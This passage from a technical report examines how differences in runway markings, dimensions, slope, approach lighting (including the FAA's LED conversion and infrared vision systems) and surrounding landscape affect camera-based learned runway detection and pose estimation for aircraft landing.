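ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 18 to Annex 14, Volume I* (2025) changes the rule on threshold stripes from 27 November 2025 and appears to extend the requirement to paved runways generally. ICAO expects airports that lack the stripes to need one to two years to add them. During that time, two otherwise similar runways may differ only because one airport has already added them.

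### Where the patterns differ

In 2010 the FAA dropped its own threshold pattern and adopted ICAO's, so the number of stripes now matches. Other details still differ.

| Feature | ICAO | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes on runways 18, 23, 30, 45 and 60 m wide | 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 | 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 |
| Size of each stripe | About 1.8 m wide, at least 30 m long | 1.75 m wide, 45.7 m long |
| Start of the aiming point, measured from the threshold | At least 150 to 400 m, depending on the landing distance | Preferably 311 m |
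| Touchdown zone | Pairs of bars at 150 m intervals, either single or grouped to show distance | Groups of three, two and one bars at 152 m intervals |
| Width of side stripes | At least 0.9 m, or 0.45 m on runways narrower than 30 m | The same |
| Runway number for a heading of 90° | 09 | 9 |
| Colour | White | White |
| Black borders | Suggested on light surfaces | Required on concrete and older asphalt, except around side stripes |

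The aiming point marking matters most for estimating the aircraft's pose. On a runway with at least 2,400 metres available for landing, ICAO places it at least 400 metres from the threshold, unless the lights that show the approach slope require another position. The American marking is 89 metres closer to the threshold. A system that used the American distance on an ICAO runway would misplace the aircraft by 89 metres along the approach. An aircraft that simply descended at three degrees towards the painted rectangles would cross the threshold about 4.7 metres higher on the ICAO runway than on the American one.

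The touchdown markings could add to the confusion. A long precision runway marked to ICAO's pattern has a pair of touchdown bars 300 metres from the threshold, almost exactly where an American runway has its aiming point. The bars are about three metres wide and the aiming point markings about nine, but from one kilometre away these widths are only roughly three and eight pixels in a LARD 2.0 picture. An airport database could prevent this confusion by storing the aiming point's position for each landing direction.

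Threshold stripes can also reveal the scale of an image. One stripe plus one gap spans about 3.6 metres under ICAO's standard and 3.5 metres under the FAA's, so a system that measured this spacing could work out the scale to within about 3% without a stored runway width. It could also estimate the width by counting stripes.

Estimating a runway's width by counting its threshold stripes can give the wrong width on some runways. On visual and non-precision runways at least 45 metres wide, ICAO allows airports to paint the runway number between two groups of stripes, with as few as three stripes in each. Six stripes normally indicate a 23-metre runway, so a system that counted them would mistake a 45-metre runway for a 23-metre one and estimate its distance at about half the true value.

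Older patterns use different spacing. *Other Runway Markings*, an undated page from a US Navy training manual, describes ten stripes on a 200-foot-wide runway. Each stripe is 12 feet wide, with three-foot gaps, so their centers are 15 feet apart. The FAA now specifies 16 stripes for that width, with centers 11.5 feet apart. A system that calculates distance using the FAA's spacing would underestimate the distance to the older runway by 23%. Few airports may still use the older pattern, but old photographs could bring it into a training set.

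### Departures from the standards

A country that doesn't follow an ICAO standard has to tell the organisation what it does instead, which may be stricter, different in kind or less protective. These notices can help identify unusual runways, but they are incomplete. ICAO admits that their timeliness is "not entirely satisfactory", and countries don't have to report departures from its recommendations. For example, a country could leave side stripes off a precision runway with good contrast without reporting it.

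ICAO requires a zero before a single-digit runway number, but the FAA forbids it in the United States. This difference would hardly affect a runway detector that draws a box, but software that reads the number to confirm the runway would need to accept both forms.

The convention governs civil aviation, so military airfields can follow separate rules, even though some also take civil flights. The British military regulation *RA3514* calls for side stripes on any paved runway that is wider than 45 metres, has poor contrast or has a precision approach aid. A wide military runway in Britain could therefore have different edge markings from a wide civil one with similar pavement.

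Informal reports describe yellow runway markings in snowy countries, most often Norway, where yellow would stand out better against snow. ICAO's standard allows only white for runways and reserves yellow for taxiways, so an applicant should check these reports against each country's notices and recent photographs. A network that has learned to associate yellow lines with taxiways might reject a runway with yellow markings. Balduzzi and colleagues' operating limits allow any colour that contrasts with the surface, but that does not show that the network can recognise yellow markings.

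Where frost lifts the pavement, the FAA also lets airports paint markings as strips 10 to 20 centimetres wide, separated by bare gaps no wider than the strips. From a distance, a camera blends the paint and pavement, so the marking may have little more than half the contrast of solid paint. The FAA warns that these markings are harder to see and bans them on Category II and III runways. Training images collected in Florida would probably not include any.

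Black borders make little difference to a camera. The American border is usually 15 centimetres wide, which is less than half a pixel in a LARD 2.0 picture even at 280 metres, the closest distance in the dataset. Borders would slightly darken the gaps between threshold stripes, but the contrast between white paint and pale concrete matters much more, and under either standard that contrast varies with the pavement.

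Side stripes have a similar limitation. ICAO's standard would require them on the invented desert strip described earlier, which has pale concrete on pale sand. The FAA might not, because the strip is a non-precision runway. But the minimum stripe on a 23-metre runway is 45 centimetres wide. In the LARD 2.0 camera it fills a whole pixel only within about 400 metres, too late to help the system find the runway.

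### Detectors that rely on threshold stripes

How much a detector depends on threshold stripes probably changes during the approach. With the LARD 2.0 camera, a 1.8-metre-wide stripe is one pixel wide at 1,600 metres. At that distance on a typical three-degree approach, the row of stripes is about 1 pixel tall if the stripes are 30 metres long, and about 1.5 pixels tall if they are 45.7 metres long. Beyond that distance, the camera blends the stripes into a pale band.

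Bougacha and colleagues placed a third of their planned positions in the last segment of the approach, between 2,500 and 280 metres out. If those positions are spread evenly, only about a fifth of all the pictures are close enough to show separate stripes. A detector with an mAP50 of 0.97 on such pictures must therefore find most runways by other features, such as their edges, overall shape or contrast with the ground. That suggests it might also find some runways without stripes.

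The suggestion needs testing because LARD 2.0 excludes runways without threshold stripes. Bougacha and colleagues kept the stripe requirement partly to remove smaller runways with other markings at the airports they chose. Their method of locating runway corners in overhead views also depends on the stripes. The published scores therefore don't measure performance on runways without stripes.

The exclusion could even worsen performance on the excluded runways. An airport with three large runways and one small unstriped runway may appear in the dataset with only the large ones labelled. If the small runway is still visible in the images, the detector learns to treat it as background. To extend the system to such runways, an engineer would have to label them and retrain it, not just remove the exclusion from the operational design domain.

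Close to the runway, missing stripes could affect pose estimation more than detection. A network trained on striped runways might still draw a good box around an unstriped one but locate the threshold poorly.

Bougacha and colleagues varied the training labels and the sources of imagery in their experiments, but not the markings. Testing the effect of markings should be fairly easy in a flight simulator. An engineer could render the same approaches with the stripes intact, shortened, recoloured and erased, then compare the boxes and the calculated poses. Because the airport, light and flight path would stay the same, any loss of accuracy would come from the markings. The causes would be harder to separate at real airports, where runways without stripes also tend to be shorter and narrower.

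### Width, length and slope

Dimensions are easier to put into a written description than appearance is. Airports publish them as numbers, and geometry predicts much of their effect.

Seen from the extended centreline, the two edges of a level runway converge towards the horizon. For a level camera pointing along the runway, the angle between them in the picture is

$$\theta = 2\arctan\!\left(\frac{W}{2h}\right)$$

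where *W* is the runway's width and *h* the camera's height above it. The distance cancels out, because moving closer makes the runway appear wider and lower in the picture in the same proportion. The table gives the angle for an aircraft 150 metres above the runway and three kilometres from the threshold, which is close to a normal approach.

| Runway width | Angle between the edges | Width at the threshold in a LARD 2.0 picture | Height at which a 45 m runway shows the same angle |
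|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m | 6.9° | 5.3 pixels | 375 m |
| 23 m | 8.8° | 6.8 pixels | 293 m |
| 30 m | 11.4° | 8.9 pixels | 225 m |
| 45 m | 17.1° | 13.3 pixels | 150 m |
| 60 m | 22.6° | 17.7 pixels | 113 m |

A pilot used to runways 45 metres wide who sees a 23-metre-wide one from a height of 150 metres may think the aircraft is almost twice as high as it is. The natural correction is to descend, which takes the aircraft below the safe path. An unusually wide runway has the opposite effect, making the aircraft seem lower than it is.

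A pose calculation has the same error if its stored runway width is wrong. A network that estimates pose directly from an image could have this error even without a stored width, because most of its training runways were 45 metres wide. Daedalean's design reduces this risk by keeping the width out of the network.

Length is much harder to judge from the approach. From the same position, Sebastian's 975-metre runway is about 11 pixels tall in the LARD 2.0 camera's image, and a 3,000-metre runway is about 22. A 4,000-metre runway is only three pixels taller than the 3,000-metre one. A one-pixel error at the far end of a 3,000-metre runway corresponds to about 270 metres of pavement. A database check that compares a runway's length with its width will therefore miss fairly large differences in length until the aircraft gets closer.

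A sloping runway can look like a level runway of a different width. If a 45-metre-wide runway rises by 1% away from the aircraft, the aircraft is 180 metres above the runway's extended surface instead of 150, and the angle between the runway's edges falls from 17.1 to 14.3 degrees, the same angle as for a level runway 37.5 metres wide.

A runway that slopes up can make a correct approach look too steep, which is known as the upslope illusion. A 1% upslope adds about 0.6 degrees to the angle between a three-degree approach path and the runway surface. A pilot who adjusted the approach until the runway looked normal would fly a path of about 2.4 degrees and be 30 metres too low three kilometres from touchdown. On a runway that slopes down, pilots tend to fly too high and land too far along.

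A camera system with an attitude sensor can tell a runway's slope from its width. The edges of a level runway meet at the true horizon, while those of a runway that rises by 1% meet about nine pixels above it in a LARD 2.0 picture. The sensor has to be accurate to well under half a degree, because an error in measured pitch would look like a slope.

That method assumes an even slope, but many runways have humps or dips. A five-metre hump halfway along a 3,000-metre runway would shift the edges there by about one pixel when the aircraft is three kilometres out. That is about half of the two-pixel error beyond which the calculated position can be wrong by hundreds of metres. The average slope alone would not show the hump, so an applicant could instead ask for an elevation profile along the centreline and limit how far the surface may depart from a straight line.

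## Approach and runway lights, and the change to LEDs

At night or in fog, pilots find a runway mainly by its lights, because they can't make out the paint or the pavement edges. Light patterns differ between countries and classes of runway, and many small runways have few lights or none. The FAA is replacing the incandescent bulbs in its approach lights with light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which look brighter to the eye but are almost invisible to many infrared cameras.

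### The main light patterns

The table compares five approach-light systems.

| System | Length | Layout | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALSF-2 | About 730 m or more | Bars of white lights every 30 m, crossbars at 150 and 300 m, red side rows over the last 300 m, and flashers farther out | American Category II and III runways |
| MALSR | About 730 m | Seven bars of white lights 60 m apart, one crossbar at 300 m, and five flashers farther out | American Category I runways |
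| Calvert | 900 m | A line of single, then double, then triple lights, with five crossbars that widen with distance from the threshold | Britain and some other countries |
| ICAO simple system | At least 420 m | One line of lights with a crossbar at 300 m | Non-precision runways |
| ODALS | About 460 m | Five flashing lights in line and one on each side of the threshold | Smaller American instrument runways |

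Crossbars give the pilot a level line for judging the aircraft's bank, but they could mislead a network whose training data did not include them. If the network mistook the MALSR crossbar for the threshold, it would place the runway 300 metres too close, and an aircraft on a three-degree path would fly about 16 metres too low. Threshold lights are green, so colour is important for telling the two apart.

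White lights up to 60 metres apart line the runway's edges, and on instrument runways they turn yellow towards the far end. Category II and III runways also have centreline lights and touchdown-zone lights, which are short white bars on both sides of the centreline over the first 900 metres.

From three kilometres away, neighbouring edge lights are less than a pixel apart in a LARD 2.0 picture, so each row blends into a thin line. These lines look like the runway's edges, but the lights may be up to three metres outside them. On a 45-metre runway, the rows could be 51 metres apart. A system that measured the gap between the rows but used the stored pavement width would underestimate the distance to the runway by 12%, or about 350 metres at three kilometres. For use at night, the database therefore needs the distance between the rows as well as the pavement width.

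The precision approach path indicator (PAPI) is a row of four lights beside the runway. Each looks white from above a set angle and red from below it. For a three-degree approach, the angles are usually 2.5, 2.83, 3.17 and 3.5 degrees, so a pilot on the correct path sees two white and two red. A 1% upslope can lead a pilot to fly a 2.4-degree path, from which all four lights would look red. A landing system whose camera could read the colours could check its glide path without a stored runway width or slope. In a LARD 2.0 picture taken from three kilometres away, lights nine metres apart are just under three pixels apart.

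A small runway may have only dim edge lights. At many American airports without a working control tower, the lights stay off until a pilot clicks the radio's transmit button, and the number of clicks sets their brightness. A written description that requires only a "lit runway" would cover all these cases.

### Why infrared sensors lose LED lights

An enhanced flight vision system (EFVS) shows the pilot a live sensor image of the scene ahead, usually infrared. It works well with incandescent lamps because they are mostly heaters. The wavelength at which a hot body radiates most strongly depends on its temperature *T* in kelvins:

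$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{2898}{T}\ \text{micrometres}$$

A filament at 2,900 K emits most strongly at about one micrometre, just beyond visible light. An ideal radiator at that temperature emits about 7% of its energy as visible light and about 37% between 1.0 and 1.7 micrometres, a band that many short-wave infrared cameras use.

An LED produces light when electrons cross a fixed energy gap in a semiconductor, so its light covers only a narrow range of wavelengths. White LEDs usually combine a blue chip with a phosphor that converts some of the blue light to longer visible wavelengths, and they emit almost nothing beyond 0.8 micrometres. A lamp housing warmed to 50°C radiates most strongly near nine micrometres and far more weakly than a filament.

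According to the FAA's *EFVS Quarterly* (2022), infrared sensors are the most common type in EFVS, and pilots may have to go around if they can't identify the required lights.

Measurements of the benefit of infrared imaging come from the incandescent era. In *Visual advantage of enhanced flight vision system during NextGen flight test evaluation*, Kramer, Harrison and colleagues describe a flight test sponsored by NASA and the FAA. Pilots flew 108 approaches in a Gulfstream G450, in reported visibilities of 600 to 3,600 feet. With the infrared image, they could see two to three times as far as with the naked eye.

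No comparable figures seem to be public for LED approach lights. An FAA spokesman told the National Business Aviation Association that the agency had evaluated LEDs with EFVS in the field and collected pilots' views, but NBAA (2025) gives no test design or results. Given the physics and the FAA's warnings, infrared displays almost certainly lose most of the light from LED lamps. It is less clear how much later a pilot sees the runway, since the sensor may still pick up terrain and buildings.

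### Remedies

One remedy is to add infrared emitters to the LED lamps. NBAA reports that a few airports, including Savannah and Las Vegas, have done this on certain runways. The FAA has no plans to do the same in its own lamps, according to the July 2026 edition of *Vision*, its EFVS newsletter. Some lamps in cold places have heaters to melt snow, but these may not be hot enough to make the lamps visible to an EFVS.

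Suitable infrared emitters are also hard to build. *Light-Emitting Diodes in Airfield Lighting Applications* (Hu, Mofle and colleagues, 2022) reviews a 2016 doctoral thesis by Hayton, who developed LEDs that emit at two micrometres. Replacing the infrared output of one approach lamp would have taken about 20 to 40 of them. A much simpler emitter for lights on tall obstacles, at 0.8 to 0.9 micrometres, was visible through night-vision goggles from 3.1 miles (5 kilometres). However, many EFVS cameras would not detect it because they work at longer wavelengths.

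A 2008 proposal by Kerr, also in the review, would use satellite timing to synchronise infrared diodes pulsing 30 times a second with a camera taking 60 frames a second. The lights would then be on in every other frame, which would help software separate them from a steady background.

The other approach is to change the aircraft's camera. Universal Avionics sells one that combines several wavelength bands. The company says it lets pilots identify LED lights in low visibility, according to AIN's *Universal's ClearVision Adapts to Airport Lighting Changes* (2024). Changing the camera seems more practical because it works at every airport, but each operator has to pay for it.

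### Which runways suit EFVS

FAA rules do not bar EFVS from runways with LED lights. Until 2016, pilots could use the display in place of natural vision only down to 100 feet above the touchdown zone. That year, the FAA's *Revisions to Operational Requirements for the Use of Enhanced Flight Vision Systems* allowed them to keep using it to touchdown. On any approach, a crew that can't see enough through the display has to go around.

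LEDs more directly affect what the FAA calls operational credit, which lets a commercial operator begin an approach when the reported visibility is below the published minimum. The agency bases the credit on the advantage a sensor has shown with incandescent lights. It may reduce or refuse the credit where the lights are LEDs, according to the spring edition of the FAA's *Vision* (2025). Carey reports in *LED Switch Could Make Vision Credit 'Irrelevant'* that, in the FAA's view, pilots with older systems may lose the benefit. Private operators can begin an approach without the credit, but they still have to see the lights.

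Crews therefore need to know which runways have LEDs, but this information was slow to become available. The minutes in the FAA's *LED Lighting at Airfields* (2019) cover more than five years of discussion. Officials first proposed a symbol on approach charts, then settled in 2024 for a text remark in the airport directory because a symbol would have taken too much time and money. The remark covers only approach lights, which the FAA owns. Airports own the other lights, and data on them are harder to collect.

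The FAA's list of certified equipment, *AC 150/5345-53D Addendum* (May 2026), notes that LED runway lights may not be compatible with infrared EFVS. The FAA also doesn't test or certify any infrared element in these lights for use with night-vision equipment.

### How far the replacement has gone

The United States had no LED approach lights in April 2019. The FAA began converting its medium-intensity systems to LEDs in early 2024 and had finished 28 of 1,032 by March 2025. It expected the conversion to take six to eight years. At a February 2026 meeting recorded in RTCA's *59th Meeting Minutes* (2026), an FAA official said installation would resume in March at 12 to 15 systems a month.

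If the FAA kept to that pace and converted none in the intervening year, it would have had about 140 to 160 LED systems by the end of November 2026, roughly 13% to 16% of the total. It would finish converting the rest between late 2031 and early 2033. Christenson explains in *Highlights from the 2025 Airport Lighting Conference in Pittsburgh* that manufacturers have largely stopped making the incandescent lamps, so the FAA has little choice but to continue.

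For several years, two runways at the same airport may have different types of approach lamps. The directory remark can appear up to two months after the change, so a landing system that relied on it could have the wrong lamp type.

### How a visible-light camera records LEDs

The evidence about infrared displays applies to learned landing systems only if they use infrared cameras. A network with an infrared camera would miss LED lights, as the display does, because the camera doesn't record their light. An ordinary colour camera does record it, but LEDs differ from the older lights in brightness, colour and timing in its images.

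In *LED Airport Lighting Behavior in Real-World Conditions*, Snyder, Scarpone and colleagues (2021) compared the brightness of 12 lamps on Cape Cod. They filmed the lamps with a visible-light camera over 293 days, from 1,800 and 2,400 feet away, and measured each lamp's contrast with its surroundings. A lamp with a contrast of 0.02 was barely distinguishable. In one low-visibility frame, two LED edge lights had contrasts of 0.08 and 0.18, while two incandescent ones had contrasts of 0.03 and 0.05. LEDs were generally brighter than incandescent lamps in fog and rain. The team had only about ten hours of video in snow.

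Their model of fog gives an idea of what the extra brightness is worth. Contrast falls with distance *X* as

$$C = C_0\, e^{-3X/V}$$

where *V* is the visibility and *C*₀ the contrast without fog. A lamp with twice the contrast stays visible (*V*/3) ln 2 farther away. In 550-metre visibility that is about 127 metres, or just under two seconds for an airliner. The real gain would be smaller, because a lamp also looks fainter with distance in clear air.

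Lights can also be too bright for the sensor. In better visibility, the measured contrast of the brightest lamps stopped rising, and Snyder and colleagues suspected that the lamps had saturated the sensor. A saturated green or red light can look white in the image. A landing system would then lose the color difference that distinguishes the threshold from a crossbar, and it could not read a PAPI.

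Mixing LEDs with older lights on one runway adds another difficulty. Hu and colleagues quote a pilot who landed at Reno in 2016, when the runway had new LED centreline lights but old edge lights. The centreline was so bright that the pilot could barely make out the edges. A camera that shortened its exposure to suit the centreline would darken the edge lights further, and a pose calculation depends on the edges. Such complaints are rare, however. Of 88,056 safety reports from 2005 to 2016, the FAA's *LED Lighting Research* counts 22 about LEDs, excessive brightness or similar problems.

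In a trial at Manchester Airport, incandescent lights turned yellower as the airport dimmed them, while LEDs stayed white. A network trained on night pictures of incandescent lights may have learned to associate runways with yellowish light, but nobody seems to have tested whether this affects how well it recognises runways with LEDs.

### Lights that vanish between frames

Some LED fixtures dim by switching on and off rapidly. Hu and colleagues report that people are particularly likely to notice the effect when the rate is below 80 pulses a second. A camera can miss much faster pulses. If a lamp pulses *f* times a second and is on for a fraction *D* of each cycle, the chance that an exposure of *T* seconds catches no light is

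$$P(\text{dark}) = \max(0,\; 1 - D - fT)$$

A lamp that pulses 100 times a second and is on 20% of the time is lit for two milliseconds and dark for eight in each cycle. A camera with a one-millisecond exposure misses the lamp in 70% of frames. With an exposure of eight milliseconds or more, the lamp appears in every frame, and at exactly ten milliseconds its brightness is always the same.

The frame rate also affects whether the camera captures the lamp. The Florida prototype's camera took six frames a second, so each frame would start two-thirds of a cycle later than the one before, and the pattern would repeat every three frames. With the one-millisecond exposure, the lamp would appear in one of every three frames or, with a 10% chance, in none. This would continue for as long as both clocks stayed steady, so averaging over several frames would not recover a lamp that appeared in none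 of them.

The worst combination, dimmed lights and a short camera exposure, is probably uncommon. Airports dim their lights mostly at night, when cameras need long exposures, and use high settings in daytime fog. This is less certain at dusk, or at night when the scene is bright enough to shorten the exposure.

The flashers in approach lights are harder for a camera to capture. They fire twice a second in a sequence that runs towards the runway, which makes them very conspicuous to pilots. If each flash lasts one millisecond, a camera with a one-millisecond exposure would catch a given flasher in only about two of the 540 frames it takes during a 90-second approach.

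### Learned detectors after sunset

During the 2021 flight test in Florida, the prototype failed to detect a runway in the evening that the FAA's pilots could see. The light was outside the prototype's stated limits. In Florida at the end of March, the sun sinks about 13 degrees an hour, so it reaches the prototype's limit of five degrees above the horizon roughly 25 minutes before sunset, when a pilot can still see a runway easily.

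The miss therefore doesn't count against the prototype's performance within its limits, but it means a crew can't judge from their own view whether such a system will work. A limit on sun angle is useful partly because software can calculate the angle from the date, time and position, and switch the system off when the angle is outside the limit.

There is little published evidence about full darkness beyond the poor night results of Paul and colleagues' small networks. Schubert and colleagues expected their picture-matching method to recognise a runway repeatedly on clear nights but lacked the recordings to prove it. They also found that distant lights in their simulator pictures seemed to be placed arbitrarily. Engineers who train a network on simulated night approaches would need to check the lights against airport drawings, or the network could learn patterns that no airport has.

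No published test seems to show how a runway-recognition network trained with one approach-light pattern performs with another. An engineer could test this by rendering the same night approach once each with ALSF-2, MALSR and Calvert lights and once with no approach lights, then comparing the positions the network calculates.

Applicants could also use the FAA's conversion programme to test the effect of lamp type with real pictures. The March edition of the FAA's *Vision* (2026) listed 18 runways due for LED approach lights, from Los Angeles to Statesboro, Georgia, and later editions update the list. An applicant could film a listed runway shortly before and after the change, in similar weather and at the same brightness setting. The runway and landscape would be the same, so any consistent difference in the network's errors would probably come from the lamps.

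## Landscape, terrain and season around the airport

For most of an approach, the runway fills only a small part of the image. The rest is fields, buildings, hills or water, and no international standard makes these look alike from one airport to another. An unfamiliar landscape should matter little to a network that uses only the runway, as long as the runway stands out from it. A network that also uses the surroundings could do badly there even if the runway is ordinary.

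### Blurring parts of the picture

Balduzzi and colleagues' runway extractor works on a cutout three times the size of the detected box. If that means three times the width and height, eight-ninths of the cutout lies outside the box. Some of that area is legitimately useful, since lines parallel to the runway's edges share their vanishing point, the horizon shows how the camera is tilted, and PAPI lights stand beside the runway. But a neighbouring runway or an unrelated building is a reliable clue only at its own airport.

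A saliency test measures how much each part of a picture affects a network's output. The engineers blurred a square of 8 by 8 pixels, ran the network again and measured how far the calculated pose moved:

$$D_x(u) = A\big(\hat\gamma(x)\big) - A\big(\hat\gamma(x_u)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original cutout, *x*ᵤ is the same cutout with the square at position *u* blurred, *γ̂* is the network, and *A* is the formula that turns the network's six output numbers into a pose. Moving the blurred square across the whole cutout produced heat maps for glide path, sideways deviation, distance and height.

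These maps cover one approach each at Brno, Buochs and Valkaria in Florida. The estimated pose depended mostly on the runway, especially its corners and lines, and on the horizon. Buochs was a partial exception, because the corners mattered less there and the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft got closer, particularly for glide path, distance and height.

In another test, the engineers blurred the whole cutout, only the runway, or only the background, and tracked the errors through each approach. At all three airports, blurring the runway nearly always caused much larger errors than blurring the background. Balduzzi and colleagues flagged a few intervals for further examination but did not give a cause.

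| Approach | Time charted | Intervals picked out, in seconds before the threshold | Share of the time charted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brno | About 84 s | Glide path, 34 to 26 | 10% |
| Buochs | About 108 s | Glide path, 90 to 75; sideways deviation, 53 to 43 | 14%; 9% |
| Valkaria | About 58 s | Glide path, 58 to 38 | 34% |

At Valkaria the interval covers the first third of the approach, when the runway looks smallest.

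### What a blur test can miss

The network had trained on all three runways, so the tests don't show what it used on unfamiliar runways, where its errors were much larger.

Blurring also changes a sharp runway edge far more than a plain field. The field looks much the same afterwards, so the pose will barely move whether or not the network uses it. The test can miss the influence of two landmarks that give the same information, because the network still has one when the engineer blurs the other. A blurred background keeps its large shapes, such as a coastline, so the network may still be using them.

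*Feature salience* (2026) raises a related concern about other kinds of heat map. It compared five methods that attribute a network's output to individual pixels against baselines such as an edge filter that ignores the network. It concluded that these explanations are driven by what stands out in a picture rather than by what is informative. Daedalean's method is less prone to this problem because it measures real changes in output. But runway corners are both informative and conspicuous, so a map that highlights them is weaker evidence than it looks.

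A more direct test would be to render the same approach with the runway surrounded by forest, then sand, then houses, and compare the estimated poses. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a landing system.

Balduzzi and colleagues say that saliency tests can't establish that a network will work beyond its training and validation data. They add that a pilot can check the result without knowing how the network reached it. The cockpit display draws the detected edges over the camera picture, and if the outline fits the runway and the database is correct, the pose is right. This is a good safeguard against gross errors, but it is much weaker at long range, where a pilot would hardly see an error large enough to matter.

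Valentin and colleagues instead examined a network's internal components, using the split between content and style described earlier. About 82% of the network's reliance was on content, including components that respond to threshold markings, pavement edges and horizon lines. The other 18% was on style, including components that respond to landscape texture. The split is a poor guide to accuracy, because a version trained from scratch had nearly the same split, 80% to 20%, but a median error on test pictures of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first network.

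The same experiment compares errors on training and test pictures, which the larger detector tests do not. The better network's median error rose from 1.3 pixels on training pictures to 1.9 on test pictures, and its mean error rose from 1.6 to 4.4. If the team kept LARD 2.0's division by airport, these figures show roughly how much error a change of airport adds, though they don't separate the effect of landscape from that of markings or layout.

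### Pavement against its background

A runway's edges are visible because the pavement and the ground reflect different amounts of light. A simple measure of contrast is

$$C = \frac{R_{\text{runway}} - R_{\text{ground}}}{R_{\text{runway}} + R_{\text{ground}}}$$

where *R* is the share of light that each surface reflects. A positive value means that the runway is brighter than the ground. The table uses round figures of 35% for pale concrete and 12% for worn asphalt. Real surfaces vary with age, moisture and the angle of the sun.

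| Surroundings and assumed reflectance | An airport with such surroundings | Concrete runway | Asphalt runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sand or lakebed, 40% | Edwards Air Force Base, California | −0.07 | −0.54 |
| Conifer forest, 4% | Rovaniemi, Finland | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Streets and roofs, 15% | Chicago Midway | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Open water, 5% | Velana, Maldives | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Fresh snow, 85% | Rovaniemi in winter | −0.42 | −0.75 |

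A concrete runway almost disappears against sand, while an asphalt one stands out clearly. Among city streets, asphalt is harder to see than concrete. A written description that approves "concrete" and "desert" separately could therefore admit concrete runways in deserts, where they are hard to see. Whether the runway is brighter or darker than its surroundings may also matter. If most training runways were brighter than the ground around them, a network could have learned to rely on that, and a dark runway on sand would not fit the pattern despite its strong contrast.

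Neither problem could have shown up in Daedalean's data. Balduzzi and colleagues found their pictures lacked desert backgrounds and said they would have to collect some.

These figures describe the ground immediately beside the pavement. Many forest and city airports have a strip of grass there, so the trees or houses affect the wider image more than they affect the pavement's edge. Water is less predictable because sunlight reflected towards the camera can make it brighter than any pavement.

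City streets add long straight lines to the landscape. At Phoenix Sky Harbor, the main street grid runs parallel to the runways, so the streets share the runways' vanishing point and could help a network find it. At Chicago Midway, the grid crosses the main runways diagonally, so a network that had learned to use streets at Phoenix could get the runway's direction badly wrong. A separate problem is that the detector may mistake individual roads and rivers for runways.

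### Hidden horizons, thresholds and corners

Buochs lies in an Alpine valley, where mountains hide much of the horizon. A crest 1,000 metres above the aircraft and 10 kilometres away appears 5.7 degrees above the true horizon. If a network treated the crest as the horizon, its estimate of the camera's tilt would be off by the same angle, almost twice the slope of a normal approach. Daedalean's network did well at Buochs, but it had been trained on data from there, so it may have learned that skyline.

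Hills and trees can also hide the runway. An obstacle of height *h*, standing *x* metres before the threshold, hides the threshold from an aircraft at height *H* and distance *d* if

$$h > \frac{xH}{d}$$

At Saint-Barthélemy in the Caribbean, aircraft approach runway 10 steeply and pass low over a hill just short of the runway. The hill would hide the threshold from an aircraft on a shallower path. Uneven ground before a threshold also disrupts radio altimeter readings, and low-visibility approvals already take this into account.

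Trees are a more common obstacle at small airports. At Hilton Head Island Airport in South Carolina, local authorities and residents argued for years over cutting trees near the runway ends. Suppose a 10-metre tree stands 100 metres before a threshold. An aircraft three kilometres from the threshold is descending at three degrees towards the aiming point, 300 metres beyond the threshold. Its line of sight to the threshold is 5.8 metres above the ground at the tree, so the tree hides the threshold and the first 78 metres of runway, even though the aircraft will clear the tree by about 11 metres. A network that mistook the first visible pavement for the threshold would place the threshold 78 metres too far away. Obstacle rules would normally forbid such a tree, but some small airfields do not meet them.

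Public datasets contain few pictures of hidden runways. Ducoffe and colleagues excluded hidden runways from their main task. Bougacha and colleagues discarded pictures whose camera position fell inside a hillside or below the ground, which may have removed more pictures of mountainous airports than of others. Some hard cases remain, and Valentin and colleagues attribute their high mean error to runways that were heavily hidden or partly outside the picture.

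Detecting lines as well as corners should help when part of the runway is hidden. In the Airbus pictures used in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, an average of 85% of the runway's corners and 94% of its lines were in view. Many of the missing corners were outside the frame, because the pictures continue to one kilometre past the threshold, so the figures don't measure how often trees block the view. During training, the software added artificial shadows and blanked out patches of the picture, which gives a network some practice with partly hidden runways.

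If only the runway's two edges and centreline are visible, the system can't determine how far along the approach the aircraft is, because moving parallel to these lines doesn't change how they appear in the image. It must also detect the threshold, the far end or a corner.

### Snow and changing vegetation

Balduzzi and colleagues' operating limits cover all seasons but exclude conditions such as snow on the runway markings. A cleared runway among snow-covered fields at Rovaniemi would therefore be within the limits, while the same runway under fresh snow would not. This distinction is sensible, but a crew would need an up-to-date report on the runway's surface to know which case applies.

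Partial clearing is harder to deal with. If ploughs clear 40 metres of a 45-metre runway, a network may detect the snowbanks as the runway's edges. A system that uses the stored width of 45 metres would then overestimate distance and height by 12.5%, which is more dangerous than underestimating them.

Seasonal changes in vegetation can alter the contrast between a runway and the ground beside it. Around Livermore in California, wild grass is green in late winter and straw-coloured in summer. If green grass reflects 8% of the light and dry grass 22%, the contrast of a worn asphalt runway goes from 0.20 to −0.29, which means the runway changes from slightly brighter than the grass to clearly darker. The label "summer" would also describe different conditions in Finland, where the ground is green in summer. An applicant could avoid this problem by recording the colour or brightness of the ground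 instead of the season.

Evidence from other vehicles suggests that snow also removes useful detail. *One year in a forest* (2026) compared camera images that a ground robot took along the same forest route on 20 August and 29 January 2025. Undisturbed snow in front of the robot looked flat and offered few features that navigation software could track. The paper cites earlier work in open country, where the features that remained in winter clustered along the horizon, too far away to measure movement accurately. Any method that tracks the ground could have similar trouble when an aircraft approaches across snowfields. A runway detector should be less affected if crews keep the pavement clear, because the runway edges stay visible and may even stand out more.

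### Recognising terrain away from the runway

Cameras can also help an aircraft navigate before the runway comes into view. Map-matching software matches features in the camera picture to those in a stored aerial or satellite image, then calculates the camera's position. Most of the ground has no standard markings, so map matching depends on the landscape far more than runway detection does.

*VISTA* (2025) describes a test in which two vehicles with downward-facing cameras covered the same route at different times of year. The four comparisons, from easiest to hardest, were summer with summer, winter with winter, early spring with late spring, and late spring with summer. Existing methods did significantly worse when the seasons looked more different. The method in *VISTA* builds its maps from segmented objects, which is meant to make it depend less on how the ground looks.

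These results probably also apply to an aircraft that matches the ground below it to a stored map. They are weak evidence of how much accuracy a runway detector would lose, because the detector looks forward at a painted surface whose shape stays the same all year. But they show that landscape changes enough within a year to make software that relies on it fail, which is a good reason to find out whether a runway network relies on landscape too.

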